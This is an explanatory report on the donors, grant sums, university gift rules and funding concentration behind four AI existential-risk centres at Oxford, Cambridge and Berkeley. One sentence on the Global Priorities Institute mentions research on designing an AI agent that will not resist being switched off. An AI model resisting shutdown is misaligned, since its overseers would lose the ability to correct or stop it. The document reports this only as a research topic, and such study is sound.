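# Donor Funding, Host Universities and the Academic Legitimacy of AI Existential-Risk Centres

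## What is a university research centre, and which ones studied existential risk from AI?

Between 2005 and 2018, academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley set up four research centres to study, among other things, how humanity might destroy itself or lose most of its potential. Artificial intelligence was one of the dangers they studied, and for some it became the main one. Private donors paid for much of the work. Two of the four centres, both at Oxford, have since closed.

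### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Cambridge centre, gave nearly the same definition in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and his first example was an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Cambridge's fundraisers use a narrower definition on the university's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page, counting only threats to the existence of the whole species.

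The argument that put AI on the list dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an explosion of self-generated machine intelligence. Good thought human survival depended on building it. When the University of Cambridge announced its centre in November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, one of the founders, used Good's idea to argue for concern. Price said gorillas are dying out because humans control their environment, and that this can happen without anyone being hostile to them.

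Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with given resources. They compare causes that most donors never compare, such as malaria treatment and pandemic prevention, and try to move money and careers towards those they judge would do the most good.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so an event that prevented that future would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused. They therefore tend to give reducing existential risk very high priority.

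People often hold existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism together, but it is possible to accept one without the others. Someone who cares only about people now living has reason enough to fear an engineered plague, and many effective altruists give to global health. The three ideas do partly share an origin. The Future of Humanity Institute, the older of the two Oxford centres, claims on its archived website to have been involved in the germination of all three. That complicates the charge that universities lent their names to effective altruism's priorities, since some of those priorities first took shape at a university.

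### How a centre differs from a department

A university research centre studies a particular topic, usually with outside money and staff on fixed-term contracts, and does little or no teaching. A department, by contrast, teaches a discipline and has permanent academic posts in it. Some centres are called institutes, but the name is a poor guide to their size. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for example, had a director and three salaried researchers in its early years.

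The University of California, which includes Berkeley, has written rules that distinguish research units from departments. Under its *Research Units* guidance, an organised research unit complements the departments and may seek outside funds, but may not offer courses for credit unless the university's president specifically allows it. *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), an earlier policy of the university's governing board, gives such units no budgeted faculty positions and does not let them confer professorial titles, so a professor who works in one holds the title through a department. Units must be reviewed periodically to continue. Campuses can also approve looser centres on their own terms, so these rules describe the standard case rather than every unit with "Center" in its name.

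Oxford and Cambridge have different rules but follow a broadly similar pattern, with exceptions. The Centre for Science and Policy's staff list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, shows that most of the Cambridge centre's staff are research associates or project managers, but one is an assistant professor.

A university research centre is normally not a separate legal entity, so a host faculty, department or school has to employ its staff, keep its accounts and sign for its money. The Future of Humanity Institute's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there almost from the start, wrote the institute's closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned readers that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. He reports that even after a funder and the university had both approved a grant, the institute could not spend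 it until the money reached an account inside the Faculty. Outside faculty members also sat on the institute's appointment panels in the early years, so a director who had won a grant could still need other people's consent to hire anyone with it. The institute closed after the Faculty declined to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

### Gifts, grants and overhead

A gift is money that a donor gives to a university for a purpose, with no promised results in return. Under the University of Oxford's *Donations* guidance, the donor may keep no explicit or implicit control over it afterwards. A research grant pays for a described project, with a budget and reporting. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) has staff weigh several signs. A precise scope of work, a fixed period, detailed technical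 reports and a duty to return unspent money all suggest that the money is not a gift. A donor may still name the area of work and ask for progress reports. Private foundations almost always write "grant", even for money that the university will book as a gift, so the funder's wording does not settle the classification.

Overhead is the share of outside funding that a university takes for buildings, administration and services. The rate varies widely by funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and was the largest funder discussed here. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* lets a university charge at most 10% on top of a project's direct costs. The rates that universities negotiate with the US government are much higher. In the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025),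 the average for on-campus research is about 59%. Universities deduct less from gifts. The University of Oxford (2024) takes 2.5% of each gift, up to £250,000, but only from gifts made after 1 August 2024, by which time its Future of Humanity Institute had closed.

Take an invented centre that wants two researchers for a year ($150,000), part of an administrator's time ($30,000) and a workshop ($20,000). Its direct costs come to $200,000. What the funder must pay depends on the kind of money:

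| Kind of money | Direct costs | University's share | Funder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, overhead capped at 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Grant, overhead at 59% | $200,000 | $118,000 | $318,000 |
| Gift, 2.5% levy | $200,000 | about $5,100 | about $205,100 |

The figure in the second row is a little too high for a real project, since negotiated rates usually exempt some costs. The researchers do the same work in every row. If housing and administering them costs close to 59%, the university pays most of that cost itself under a capped grant or a gift. Oxford's levy doesn't help the host faculty much either, because the university spends it on fundraising and alumni relations.

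Unrestricted funding is money that a centre may spend on any work within its mission. Oxford's accountants use the word more narrowly, for money that serves the general purposes of a department or the whole university. They generally class a large donation earmarked in writing for one unit inside a department as restricted, even if the unit's director may spend it on any work within the unit's mission.

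Researchers on new topics value this freedom more than most. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The institute's staff wrote the promised reports while trying to keep time for the questions they cared about more. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that, without private philanthropists, "we have to chase academic funding pots". Some donors later bypassed the university's accounts by giving through an outside charity that receives donations and spends them on behalf of a university centre.

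### The four centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a technology writer who was also funding a new school for interdisciplinary research at the university, provided the seed money. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom says he wanted "a little space" where people could work full-time on big-picture questions. For the first few years, much of the institute's work concerned human enhancement. In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By then AI safety was one of the institute's main subjects, and AI governance followed in 2017. The staff reached about 40 before the pandemic. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

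The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began with a chance meeting between Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn remarked that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone in the industry believed this, and introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had published a book on catastrophic risk in 2003. The three founded the centre at Cambridge in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. The centre studies AI alongside biological and environmental risks and the general problem of managing dangerous technology. In 2016 it launched a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and challenges of AI more broadly. Both now belong to the Institute for Technology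 and Humanity, which dates from November 2023, according to its *About* page.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI came from inside computer science. Its leader was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook. The centre announced its launch grant on 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). It studies value alignment, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, explained as training machines to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on goals programmed at the start. Its first list of topics included inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system works out people's goals from their behaviour. The principal investigators and collaborators already held professorships at Berkeley, Cornell or Michigan, so unlike most of the Oxford institute's researchers, they did not depend on their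 centre for their jobs.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves founded the Global Priorities Institute in 2018, also in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its stated mission, the closest of the four to effective altruism, was to address unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists wrote about population ethics, charitable giving and animal welfare as well as AI. Part of the AI work was on how to design an agent that will not resist being switched off. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

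"AI existential-risk centre" is therefore a loose label. It describes the Berkeley centre well and the Future of Humanity Institute in its later years fairly well, but AI was one of several subjects at Cambridge and at the Global Priorities Institute.

### Scholarly standing and institutional prestige

People who say that these centres gave AI risk "academic legitimacy" may mean scholarly standing or institutional prestige. Scholarly standing is credit that specialists give through peer review, citation and appointment, as when a referee recommends a paper after checking its argument. Institutional prestige is credit that outsiders give to a person or an idea because of the university's name, as when a newspaper reader takes a worry seriously because it comes from Oxford, without necessarily having read any of the research.

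The Global Priorities Institute has a strong claim to scholarly standing because its staff published in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. But peer review gives standing to particular arguments rather than a whole cause, and those arguments include criticism from within the institute. "High Risk, Low Reward", which institute philosopher David Thorstad published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023, challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

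The founders of the Cambridge centre openly sought prestige. They wanted to steer a fraction of the university's intellectual resources, and "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre ...", toward humanity's survival. Price asked what better place there could be to give the issues "prominence and academic respectability". The Associated Press headline *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) named the university but not the three founders. The centre was then still a proposal, almost three years from its first postdoctoral researcher, so any credit readers gave it that week cannot have rested on its research. Berkeley got similar coverage four years later, when Carmichael wrote in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* that the university had joined "a growing list of reputable institutions" working on the danger. But Berkeley's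 centre also had a leader whom AI specialists already respected.

Open Philanthropy described its Berkeley grant as field-building, meaning deliberate work to turn a topic into a recognised area of research with people, agendas and money. It hoped that a well-funded centre "at a major university" would secure the topic's place within machine learning. It also gave the centre a 50% chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years and having a reasonably good reputation in the field. One or more of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers were to judge that reputation, although the condition sounds like a test of scholarly standing.

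Price's defence of relying on the university's name was that if a risk is real and academics avoid it because it sounds like science fiction, their avoidance adds to the danger. Sandberg describes the same trap in funding, where academic funders prefer work that already has prestige, a track record and a place in an established discipline, and a new topic has none of these. On this view, somebody has to lend a new topic credibility before specialists will examine it. Sandberg recalls that when AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, institute members began publishing at the practitioners' own conferences, where specialists could reject their papers. The defence is much weaker for a donor or official who acted on the university's name alone than for readers who waited to see whether specialists accepted the work.

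## Who paid for these centres, and how much?

Open Philanthropy awarded about $43.7 million to three of the four centres, roughly two thirds of the traceable funding for all four. The exception is Cambridge, whose largest known grants came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is not part of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also began funding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute late, and the institute depended mostly on James Martin's school for its first decade. These sums are awards, and a centre may have spent much less than it was awarded.

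### The main donors

Martin paid for the Future of Humanity Institute's start through his school, now the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg recalls that Martin also argued for the institute on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said that its mission remained the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). All its grants discussed here predate the new name. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both publish pages about the same grants, so anyone totalling them can easily count one twice.

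Jaan Tallinn, one of the Cambridge centre's three founders, also gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area non-profit that works on AI risk. Fortune (2020) traced his fear of superhuman AI to his early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google's parent now owns. It also cited a rival publication's estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019.

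Since 2019, Tallinn has given to the centres mainly on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund" and evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors. The fund started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside charity to which Tallinn had given the money, so the earliest grants the fund made from its own account were also largely his money.

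Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, contributed one gift in 2015, which reached Oxford and Cambridge through the Future of Life Institute.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Sandberg lists the institute's main funders in a note to his closing history. The table adds the smaller grants that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have published.

| Donor | Year | Sum | Purpose |
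|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through his school | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Study of long-range technological change |
| A private donor | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Supplement to the school's second grant |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
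| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | AI research and policy |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $115,652 | Biosecurity |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity, big-picture strategy and training |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral students |
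| Open Philanthropy | After 2018 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Research Scholars Programme |
| Open Philanthropy | Undated | $430,000 | Administration, and a survey of economists |
| Tallinn and others, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020–2021 | About $1.0m | Research Scholars Programme, AI governance and general help |

Amlin, a reinsurance company, was worried that an error in one catastrophe model could hurt many insurers at once, because they all relied on the same few models. The institute studied the problem and produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute later took it over. The Research Scholars Programme, which appears three times in the table, gave young researchers two years at the institute to find their own questions.

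The first five rows add up to £4.385 million for the first decade. The true sum may be slightly lower, because the £225,000 supplement could also be part of the £760,000 from private individuals. Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2018 grants, promised within about sixteen months, come to £14.9 million, which is 3.4 times what Sandberg lists for the previous ten years.

Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was a maximum. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists only £6 million as an up-front commitment, with the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page, last revised in January 2021, gives the committed part as $12,250,810, which is between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The remainder depended on successful hiring.

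The total for the Future of Humanity Institute's first decade is too low because it leaves out $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute and the EU-funded project on human enhancement, for which Sandberg gives no sum. Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors, which adds up to 100% without either source. Yet when the institute welcomed Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, it wrote that "large block academic grants" provided much of its funding. Sandberg's breakdown therefore probably omits public research money.

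These corrections partly cancel out. Counting only the committed part of the 2018 award lowers the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.5, and adding the Future of Life Institute's money to the first decade lowers it further, to about 2. But Sandberg also leaves out five smaller Open Philanthropy grants, worth $6.1 million in all, most of which certainly came after 2018. Including them raises the ratio to nearly 3. "About three times" is therefore a fair summary of what Open Philanthropy awarded, but not of what the institute spent. Sandberg reports, without giving a figure, that a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

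Sandberg also describes Open Philanthropy's support as "generous and unrestricted", which fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 one. Good Ventures' *Future of Humanity Institute* page describes the 2017 grant as general support, which the institute planned to use mainly for reserves and new hires. The 2018 package was earmarked for specific areas, with the largest amounts for the training programme, biosecurity researchers and AI governance staff. The institute could still choose its questions within those areas, but it could not spend the £13.3 million on whatever it liked.

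### Musk's gift, and why its size varies

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, and the institute invited proposals for the first $6 million.

Musk donated the money on the condition that the institute pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it hard to spend the whole budget if the institute also funded projects lasting one or two years. Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely and had one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), help review the first applications. It added $1,186,000 because it decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The grants capped universities'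 overhead at 15%.

The largest grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence". Nearly 300 teams applied to the program, and the 37 winners shared roughly $7 million. Musk supplied about five sixths of that money and Open Philanthropy the rest. Open Philanthropy meant its share to fund additional projects that would otherwise have been turned down, so Musk probably paid for most or all of Bostrom's centre.

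The £1 million figure comes from the universities. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) announced a £1 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre jointly. At mid-2015 exchange rates, $1.5 million was a little under £1 million, so the figure covers only the centre grant. Nine years later, the Oxford Times correctly reported that the institute had received "part of" a £1 million grant.

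Sandberg's $1.8 million is about $300,000 more than the centre grant. Oxford's announcement mentions three other Oxford projects that won money in the same round, and the winners included Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who both worked at the institute. Their projects probably account for most of the difference. If so, Sandberg has counted the whole joint grant as the institute's, including Cambridge's share. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the two centres as receiving the money "together", and neither university's announcement gives the split.

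### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Berkeley's record is simpler. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch and then renewed its support on a larger scale.

| Donor | Year | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
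| Tallinn | 2020 | $779,000 | General support |
| Tallinn | 2021 | $898,000 | Work of Andrew Critch, a researcher at the centre |
| Tallinn, through an outside charity | 2021–2023 | $1,047,000 | Collaboration with the centre |
| Jed McCaleb, through an outside charity | 2021 | $250,000 | Collaboration with the centre |

The three Open Philanthropy grants come to $17.7 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* page for the 2021 renewal gives only the amount after a change in April 2024, so it is unclear whether the grant grew or shrank, or by how much. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* page for 2019 states the purpose of that year's small grant. Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur McCaleb together gave $3.0 million, all on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation.

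Before the launch, Stuart Russell told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and might later grow to about $7 million a year. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of that first-year budget. The renewal averaged $2.4 million a year, about a third of the level Russell hoped to reach eventually. Either the centre raised a lot of money elsewhere or it stayed smaller than he had planned.

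Russell had other funders, but their grants supported his own research and his students. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had promised about $1.5 million over ten years. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for a decision. It considered such grants very competitive and knew of nobody else likely to give the centre substantial money soon.

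Grant lists also leave out Berkeley's own contribution. The centre could use its professors' time without paying their full salaries, whereas at the Future of Humanity Institute a grant usually had to cover the full cost of employing a philosopher. A dollar of outside money therefore probably bought more research at Berkeley than at Oxford.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

| Donor | Year | Sum | Purpose |
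|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | Unknown share of £1m | Joint AI policy centre with Oxford |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2015–2018 | $2,744,668 | Extreme risks from technology |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2019–2022 | $1,606,435 | A general science of global risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | $90,000 | General support, in two grants |
| Tallinn | 2021 | $145,000 | General support |
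| Tallinn, through an outside charity | 2020–2021 | $57,000 | Collaboration with the centre |

The Templeton World Charity Foundation spends money left by the investor John Templeton. Its first grant to the centre began in October 2015, a month after the first postdoctoral researchers arrived, and probably paid for much of the early research. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a project that covered AI, biotechnology and other dangers, and also aimed to enlarge the community of scholars and policymakers who knew about them. AI was less prominent in the second grant, which the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes as work on how risks such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI interact.

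Tallinn's contribution is the hardest to measure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list begins in 2019, seven years after he helped found the centre, so it omits any earlier gifts, including seed money. The list records $292,000 to the centre, which is small compared with his gifts elsewhere. In the first half of 2021 he gave the centre $145,000 for general support and, in the same round, $1 million to the Cambridge research group of David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. In 2024 he gave $280,000 to the university's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Counting either of the last two gifts as the centre's income would greatly overstate his recorded support for it.

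The Leverhulme money went to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and was not general income for its sister centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley all had ties to the Leverhulme Centre, but it was a separate unit.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Open Philanthropy's known grants to the Global Priorities Institute paid for operating costs. The first, of £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million), went through an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Open Philanthropy published it without a date, but a later grant page mentions support in February 2023, almost certainly this grant. Open Philanthropy later awarded two more grants totalling £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million), through the same charity and the university. The three grants total £4.46 million (about $5.6 million).

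There was also a grant in August 2022, whose size is not in these records. The institute opened in 2018, so the known sums cover only its later years and cannot show how much it depended on Open Philanthropy over its lifetime. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to the institute, although Tallinn was funding work at the other three centres during the same period.

### How concentrated was the funding?

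Dividing the largest funder's awards by all recorded awards gives a rough measure of a centre's dependence on one donor. The figures below use approximate exchange rates of $1.60 to the pound for the Future of Humanity Institute's first decade and $1.10 to the euro for its European grant. Other plausible rates change the institute's overall share by only one or two percentage points.

| Centre | Largest recorded funder | Share of recorded awards |
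|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | 60% by Sandberg's count, about 45% with the Future of Life Institute's money |
| Future of Humanity Institute, from 2017 | Open Philanthropy | 86% to 95% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, whole life | Open Philanthropy | About 63% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Open Philanthropy | About 86% |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation | 71% to 94% |
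| Global Priorities Institute | Open Philanthropy | Cannot be calculated |

The lifetime figure for the Future of Humanity Institute is misleading because its two main donors barely overlapped. For most of its life the institute relied on one or the other, and it relied more heavily on the second. From 2017, the second donor's share of funding was 86% if all of the European grant is counted in that period, and 95% if none of it is.

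Berkeley's 86% falls to about 78% if Russell's own grants from the Future of Life Institute, DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust count as the centre's funding. It would fall further if the professors' time were included at a fair value.

Cambridge's figure is the least reliable. It is 94% if none of the joint 2015 grant went there and 71% if all of it did. The recorded total is only $4.6 million to $6.1 million, against about $32 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, and it leaves out Tallinn's early giving. A few large unrecorded gifts would change the Cambridge percentage a great deal, but changing the figures for Berkeley, or for Oxford after 2017, would take many millions.

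The shares also make the donors look more separate than they were. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy added to the same pool. Several of Tallinn's grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which he had funded. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Moskovitz and Tallinn are both listed as sources of money for dozens of organisations. Neither the Cambridge nor the Berkeley centre is a named recipient in that round, but a new centre that lost one of these two donors could no longer assume that the other would judge it independently.

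## What rules govern donated money in a university, and why did some of it go through outside charities?

Universities check donors for crime, scandal and threats to academic freedom, and they decide for themselves which staff to appoint. The rules still allow a donor to choose the topic, back a particular leader and stop paying when a grant ends. Some donors to the existential-risk centres also paid outside charities to hire people and buy things for university researchers. They did so mainly for speed, but it also meant that many of the university's checks did not apply to the spending. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team left Oxford altogether.

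### From first approach to renewal

Suppose an American offers a research centre at the University of Cambridge £600,000, in three yearly payments, to employ two researchers. Under the university's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), the head of the host department first contacts the fundraiser for that part of the university, so that several departments do not approach the same donor at once. A head whose own post or research would benefit must report the conflict of interest and may have to withdraw from the process.

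The head of a department can accept up to £100,000 after a brief check on the donor. Larger gifts need the approval of the vice-chancellor, who leads the university. The limit applies to the whole pledge, even if it is paid in instalments, plus any earlier gifts from the same donor to the same department. The two sides then sign an agreement on the purpose, the payments and the reports the donor will receive. The fundraising office releases the money only to an account reserved for that purpose, and the department promises to spend it as agreed.

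Cambridge tells departments not to commit money they have not received, so a department promised three yearly payments can wait for all three before recruiting, offer one-year contracts that depend on the next payment, or cover any missed payment itself. A donor who pays £200,000 a year may therefore leave two researchers on one-year contracts without asking for this. The university employs them on its own pay scales, even if the donor would happily pay more.

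During the grant, the donor gets reports and some account of how the money is spent, but no private access to the results. The university has no claim to a fourth payment after the third.

At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute had the most trouble with the later steps. Sandberg reports that staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant into the institute's account. The institute's administrators made this a joke unit of work, "the Oxford". Senior people from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. Sandberg also complains that the preference for conventional academic careers sometimes shut out candidates from under-represented groups.

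The short contracts were partly the institute's own choice. University rules hardly ever allowed it to dismiss anyone, so it hired people for two or three years. Sandberg roughly estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The University of Oxford's *Guidance for accepting University research funding and donations related to fossil fuels* (2022) names the Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding as the deciding body. The university's *Donations and research funding* statement gives the general grounds for its decisions. Christ Church, an Oxford college, adopted the university's guidelines, and its *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020) contains a fuller version of them. Berkeley follows the University of California's *Development Reference Guide* (2025).

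| University | Who decides | Main grounds for refusing | What a donor may not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding | Crime, bribery, tobacco, threats to academic freedom, harm to reputation | The university's decisions |
| Cambridge | Head of department up to £100,000, then the vice-chancellor, with a committee's advice from £4 million | Ethical or reputational harm, limits on free inquiry | Appointments, choice of scholarship holders, spending decisions after the gift |
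| California | Head of the campus up to $10 million, then the university's president; the governing board for exceptions to policy or unfunded commitments | Illegality, legal or reputational risk, threats to academic freedom | Choice or veto of professors, scholarship holders and research award winners |

California's guide calls the powers in its last column "unadvisable", mostly for tax reasons, but does not ban them outright. Under US law a gift is complete only when the donor has given up control, so a donor who keeps a veto may lose the tax deduction.

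These reviews examine the donor much more closely than the research. The terms of reference in the University of Cambridge's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs* leave risks arising from the research's purpose to other university bodies. The committee looks at reputation and may consider ethics. Heads of department must check that a gift fits their plans, but this check is not a specialist assessment of the research's arguments. By accepting money to study AI risk, Cambridge therefore gave the topic very little scholarly standing, even if newspaper readers concluded otherwise.

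Under today's rules, the most senior reviewers would also probably see little of the centres' money. No recorded award to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk comes near Cambridge's current threshold of £4 million. The threshold was £1 million in 2001, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's first award, worth roughly £1.8 million, would have exceeded that if the university had treated it as a donation. California has also raised its threshold. Until July 2019, the head of a campus could accept gifts of only up to $5 million without higher approval. Open Philanthropy's launch grant to Berkeley was slightly larger, so it would have needed that approval if Berkeley booked it as a gift.

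Under Oxford's guidelines, as Christ Church adopted them, the university assesses every gift but presumes that a donor it has already approved will pass again unless something has changed. If that rule applied in 2018, the presumption favoured Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million award, because Oxford had accepted £1.6 million from the same donor a year earlier. Oxford can reopen an approval only if it receives information that it could not reasonably have known at the time.

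### What a donor can still decide

Oxford states that it accepts funding only if the money "will not have an influence on decision making at the University". Taken literally, this would rule out most large gifts. A donor who offers millions for AI safety research changes whom Oxford hires, because without the money it would hire fewer people in that field or none. In practice, all three universities let donors name a purpose, and California's guide treats restricting a gift to a broad area of research as normally harmless.

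A donor can start by choosing the topic. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2018 package for the Future of Humanity Institute set aside money for biosecurity and AI governance. Under Cambridge's guidance, one sign of a true donation is that the idea came from the university. Cambridge's own existential-risk centre is an awkward case because Jaan Tallinn was both a founder and a donor.

A donor can also choose a leader without appointing anyone. California's guide warns against gifts for the benefit of a named person, and it calls a gift to a "Dr. Smith in his absolute discretion" a borderline case. But it accepts a gift for a research project that Dr. Smith runs. Similarly, a donor who admires one professor can wait for that professor to propose a centre and turn down proposals from others. The university had already given Stuart Russell his chair when Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for the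 Berkeley centre, so the donor chose only which professor's centre would exist.

Sandberg concludes from the institute's nineteen years that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than "big funding". A three-year grant gives researchers enough time to write papers, but it may be too short to persuade a good researcher to leave a permanent job.

A donor's strongest influence over a centre is probably the decision whether to renew funding, because the donor needs no reason to refuse. No university committee reviews that refusal, and a donor who refuses has not interfered with any appointment or result. The strength of this influence depends on whether the centre has another donor to ask. For the Future of Humanity Institute after 2017 and for the Berkeley centre, one funder supplied more than four fifths of the recorded money.

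The Charles Koch Foundation's *2016 George Mason University Law Agreement* (2021) shows the same donor leverage written into a contract. The foundation, a conservative American donor, was funding scholarships at the Virginia university's law school. The university's fundraising body had to send a request each spring, and the foundation was to respond about two months later. The agreement set amounts for five years, from "up to" $500,000 in 2016 to "up to" $3 million in 2018 and 2019, for a possible total of $10 million. This wording appears to have let the foundation give less in any year.

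### The Koch agreements at George Mason University

Earlier Koch agreements with George Mason, dating from 2006 to 2009, went further by giving the donor a formal part in appointments. They funded professors at the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that the foundation named two of the five members of the committees that selected these professors. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who did not meet the agreed standards. These terms became public in 2018, when the university released the documents to a former student who had spent years requesting them.

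The university's president, Angel Cabrera, admitted that the agreements fell short of the academic independence he expected, but insisted that they gave donors no control over academic decisions. John Hardin of the Charles Koch Foundation went further in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (Hardin, 2018), denying that donors had any say in hiring or firing. Cabrera's point about control stands, because two votes out of five cannot appoint anybody, but Hardin's denial is hard to believe when a vote on a selection committee gives a person a say. The foundation adds that the agreements were long obsolete and that none of its current ones has such a clause.

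The written rules at the other three universities are less of a barrier to an arrangement like George Mason's than they first appear. Cambridge excludes donor control of appointments, and California advises against giving donors the power to select or veto professors, but a minority of seats arguably gives a donor neither. Oxford's ban on donor influence would cover such an arrangement, but the ban is so broad that it can't be applied consistently. Much therefore depends on whether the people reviewing an agreement would tolerate these terms.

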